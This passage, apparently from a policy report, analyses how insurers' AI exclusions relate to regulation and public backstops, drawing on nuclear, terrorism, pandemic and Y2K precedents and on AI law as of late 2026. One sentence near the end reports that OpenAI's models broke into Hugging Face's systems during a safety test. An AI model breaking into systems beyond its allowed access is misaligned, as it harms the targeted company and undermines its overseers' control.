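Price-Anderson has also changed since 1957, and by the early 1980s private money had replaced the government's layer for large reactors. Today each operator buys $500 million of cover, and if an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country share the excess, up to roughly $16 billion in total. A $2 billion accident would cost them about $16 million for each of some 95 reactors. If damages exceed that total, Congress has promised only to consider what to do. CSIS recommends a version of this for AI, with federal money above an industry layer. It cites *Underwriting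 the Agent Economy*, which suggests about $500 million from private insurers, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

Nuclear law directs claims from anywhere in the supply chain to the reactor's insurance, but AI liability currently moves in the opposite direction. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to what the customer paid it in the previous twelve months. A business that pays $60,000 a year and loses a $5 million injury suit over the model's output could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to compensate customers for some intellectual property claims. For everything else, customers depend on their own insurance, and insurers have been filing to exclude that cover.

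### The pandemic bills of 2020

In March 2020 New Jersey legislators drafted the first bill to make insurers pay for business closures even if the policy excluded viruses. It would have applied to businesses with fewer than 100 full-time employees, and insurers that paid could have recovered the money through a charge on other insurers in the state. Several other states considered similar bills, but none enacted one. The US Constitution limits states' power to rewrite existing contracts, and insurers argued that the cost would bankrupt them. Their trade association estimated small businesses' losses at more than $250 billion a month, compared with about $800 billion of capital in the property and casualty industry.

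The Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, which Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced in May 2020, proposed a government backstop for future pandemics that copied much of the terrorism programme. Once a pandemic had caused $250 million of insured losses, the government would have paid 95% of losses above each insurer's deductible, up to $750 billion a year. Insurers that joined would have had to offer pandemic cover. The main insurance trade groups preferred a scheme in which the government alone carried the risk and insurers only helped to administer it. Congress passed neither. CSIS lists pandemics alongside terrorism and nuclear accidents as risks that the private market would cover only with government support, but the government never provided that support for business interruption.

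Congress created a backstop for terrorism but not for pandemics, probably in part because it had already sent businesses hundreds of billions of dollars in emergency loans and grants during the pandemic, which took away the urgency. The demand for a backstop also came from different groups. After 2001, mortgage lenders could refuse to finance a building that had no terrorism cover, and in the 1950s manufacturers could refuse to build a reactor without liability cover. After 2020, few lenders or suppliers refused to deal with a restaurant because it had no pandemic cover, so the exclusions did not stop many new transactions.

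### Do exclusions cause regulation?

CSIS makes the strongest claim for the influence of exclusions. It calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI in the United States and says insurers are "regulating by withdrawal". On this view, companies treat an activity they can't insure as if the law had banned it, and governments then have to respond. The non-profit Fathom sponsored the research, and one of CSIS's four recommendations is to license the independent AI auditors that Fathom has proposed.

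The rival explanation is that one shock leads insurers to exclude a risk and governments to regulate it, without either response causing the other. The attacks of September 2001 fit both explanations, so earlier attacks are a better test. A bomb at the World Trade Center in 1993 cost insurers about $500 million, and another destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Congress passed an anti-terrorism law in 1996 but created no federal backstop for insurers, who kept covering terrorism at no extra charge. In 2001 new airport security rules again followed within weeks, but the backstop came only after reinsurers had withdrawn, insurers had added exclusions and property owners had complained. The 2001 losses were about a hundred times those of 1993, which weakens the comparison, but it still suggests that governments respond to attacks with rules to reduce the hazard whether or not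 insurers exclude the risk, and create a backstop only when insurers do exclude it.

Exclusions introduced without a shock have led to less regulation. ISO's 2006 virus exclusion led to no new hazard rules or backstop in almost fourteen years. The Y2K exclusions led several states, including Texas, Kansas and Missouri, to adopt rules on policy wording because officials worried that small businesses would lose cover. A shock can also lead to neither exclusions nor regulation, as happened with the CrowdStrike outage.

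British pressure over silent cyber was meant to protect insurers and led to more exclusions, while American limits on Y2K clauses protected customers from exclusions insurers had already filed. Whether a wording rule comes before or after the exclusions depends largely on whether officials are more worried about insurers or their customers.

Exclusions could also influence the law on who pays for injuries. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, considers proposals for strict liability, which would make companies that sell AI commercially pay for the harm it causes without proof of carelessness. He objects that many victims already have health insurance, so the companies' liability cover would insure the same injury a second time and customers would pay for both through higher prices. AI exclusions would remove some of that duplication, but they could also leave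 a small company liable for an injury it cannot pay for, which weakens one of the usual arguments for strict liability.

### AI law in December 2026

For AI, whether exclusions came before regulation depends on which exclusion form is counted. ISO published its exclusions in July 2025, five months after the EU's first bans on certain uses of AI took effect. But *The Silent Line*, a briefing by the law firm McGinnis Lochridge, gives Berkley's exclusion form an edition date of June 2024. If that date is right, Berkley had finished its wording before the EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Legislators had published the Act's text by then, and Berkley's definition of AI largely matches it. The Act seems to have influenced the exclusion's wording more than its timing.

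The main measures stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU product liability directive | Applies from 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI liability directive | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Repealed in May 2026 before it took effect, with a narrower law due on 1 January 2027 |
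| New York's law on companion chatbots for children | Signed in October 2026, effective 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut's licences for independent AI auditors | Pilot begins in July 2027 |
| White House commitments by AI companies | Voluntary |

According to CSIS, the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to apply. The Act's bans and its rules for general-purpose models were already in effect, and its transparency rules began on schedule in August. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

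The product liability directive matters more directly to insurers because it affects who can sue. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system can claim against its maker without proving carelessness. Courts can presume a defect where the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove one. The directive applies to products sold from 9 December onward and covers harm to individuals, so a business that loses money because of bad AI advice still needs another legal basis for a claim. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor whom CSIS quotes, thinks the reform keeps the limits that made the 1985 version "largely ineffective". If he is right, it adds little risk for European insurers, but if he is wrong, they would probably start to exclude or price AI in product liability policies before other policies.

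American hazard rules come mostly from the states. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had passed over 100 AI laws by 1 July, and Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump's push to stop patchwork* gives Brennen's exact count as 109 laws in 29 states. Rosanes reported that insurers had filed generative AI exclusions in 49 states by the end of July, so at least 20 states had exclusions on file but had passed no AI law that term. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that exclusions drive legislation, although those states could have passed laws earlier or could still do so.

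Levy (2026), in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, describes legislators moving from broad laws on biased AI systems to narrower ones on children's chatbots, AI at work and catastrophic risks. Colorado also narrowed its AI law. Its original act covered "high-risk" AI systems in general, and the legislature replaced it after what Benesch's *AI Reporter July 2026* (2026) calls "federal and industry pushback". According to McGinnis Lochridge, the new law covers automated decisions and still applies to insurers.

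The laws that remain can add to the claims insurers want to avoid. New York's chatbot law lets the state attorney general sue a developer for money or have its chatbot shut down (Levy 2026, *New York State Bans 'Unsafe' Chatbots for Kids*). In October, eight states sued OpenAI under existing consumer protection laws. Berkley's exclusion already lists demands from regulators to investigate or respond to AI risks.

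Federal law has changed little. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". By mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of having sued a state or withheld money under the order, and in October Levy said Congress was still doing little. The commitments AI companies signed at the White House in September are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Underwriters who can't see inside an AI model might find those audits useful, if the companies share them.

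### What insurance supervisors have asked for

Supervisors in all four places have issued guidance on AI, but it deals mainly with insurers' own use of AI and with AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Regulation Tomorrow describes two letters from Australian regulators. On 30 April 2026, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority told banks, insurers and pension trustees that their oversight of AI often didn't work in practice, and threatened enforcement where that oversight failed. On 8 May, the securities regulator told financial firms to strengthen their cyber defences urgently. Both letters affect insurers, but neither was about the wording of the policies they sell.

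Britain's PRA set out its plans in *Letter from Gareth Truran and Shoib Khan* (2026), sent to the chief executives of British insurers on 15 January. *The PRA's Insurance Supervision Priorities for 2026* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that the PRA supports insurers' use of AI but views it chiefly as a matter of financial soundness and operational resilience. Silent AI would fit under financial soundness, as silent cyber did. According to McGinnis Lochridge, Britain's conduct regulator, the FCA, is applying its existing rules on customer treatment and managers' responsibility instead of writing separate AI rules.

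In August 2025, the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI systems outside the AI Act's prohibited and high-risk categories (AAE, the European actuaries' association, 2025). In July 2026, EIOPA and the EU's banking and markets supervisors warned that the newest AI models speed up cyberattacks. EIOPA's *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026) encourages firms to improve how they prevent, detect and manage such attacks.

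American state regulators have also focused on insurers' own systems. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026) supports state oversight of how insurers use AI and opposes a federal law that would displace it. From March to September 2026, twelve states, including Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, tested a tool for examining insurers' AI governance. PYMNTS lists those three as the states that have approved the most requests to exclude AI.

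As of early December 2026, no supervisor in these places was known to have publicly told insurers to state in every policy whether AI losses are covered. CSIS recommends that American regulators set a deadline for insurers to do this, and accepts that some would respond by adding exclusions, as they did with cyber. The argument for this requirement resembles the one the PRA made in 2016. A 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, which CSIS quotes, found that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI", so a lot of insurers can't measure the AI risks they may already be covering.

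### Whether any state has refused

State regulators have rejected only a few individual AI filings. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a state refusing every AI exclusion or forbidding insurers to attach one to every policy. Minnesota is the closest candidate because it had no exclusion records, but Rosanes gives no reason for this, and insurers may not have sought or obtained approval there. Texas took a step of this kind with Y2K exclusions in 1998.

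A second round of forms will give regulators another chance. Verisk confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was considering exclusions for AI agents, according to CSIS. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during a safety test. The incident can't have prompted Verisk's work, so drafting again began without waiting for a large insured loss.

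### The order to expect

Hazard rules for AI will probably keep arriving both before and after exclusions, as they did with asbestos, and for reasons that have little to do with insurance. Legislators are responding to harm to children, unfair decisions about workers and fear of catastrophe. Liability law is the exception, because a new right to sue should prompt exclusions in the lines of insurance it affects. The forecast about hazard rules would be wrong if legislators began to cite the loss of insurance as their main reason for new AI safety duties, or if the states that passed those duties were mostly ones where customers had lost cover. So far, exclusion filings are spread too evenly across states to show such a pattern, and there is no reliable count of customers who have lost cover.

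Rules on wording should come after the first AI exclusions everywhere, since insurers drafted theirs without being told to. In Britain, supervisors will probably demand clear wording before AI exclusions are widely used, because London insurers rarely used their cyber clause until supervisors acted. If London insurers widely adopted AI exclusions without such a demand, that would contradict this prediction. American states are more likely to limit the exclusions after small businesses complain about refused claims. If a state restricted them in 2027, while they were still uncommon, that would show that the Y2K pattern had returned and that regulators can act on the filings alone.

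A public backstop for AI is likely to come last, after exclusions are in wide use and probably after a very large loss. Both terrorism schemes followed this order. Nuclear power is the counterexample, but nuclear companies would not build until the government acted, whereas AI companies are already building. If the United States enacted an AI backstop before 2028, without such a loss and while most businesses were still covered, that would be strong evidence against this order.

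China may show sooner whether government backing can come before exclusions. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines that call for reserves to support insurance for AI and other favoured technologies, according to CSIS, and the state-controlled insurer PICC already covers some claims over AI-generated content. The guidelines don't yet commit the state to paying for a catastrophe. If China makes that commitment without a wave of exclusions or a disaster prompting it, the order seen with terrorism, in which governments waited for private cover to fail, will look specific to the American and British insurance markets.
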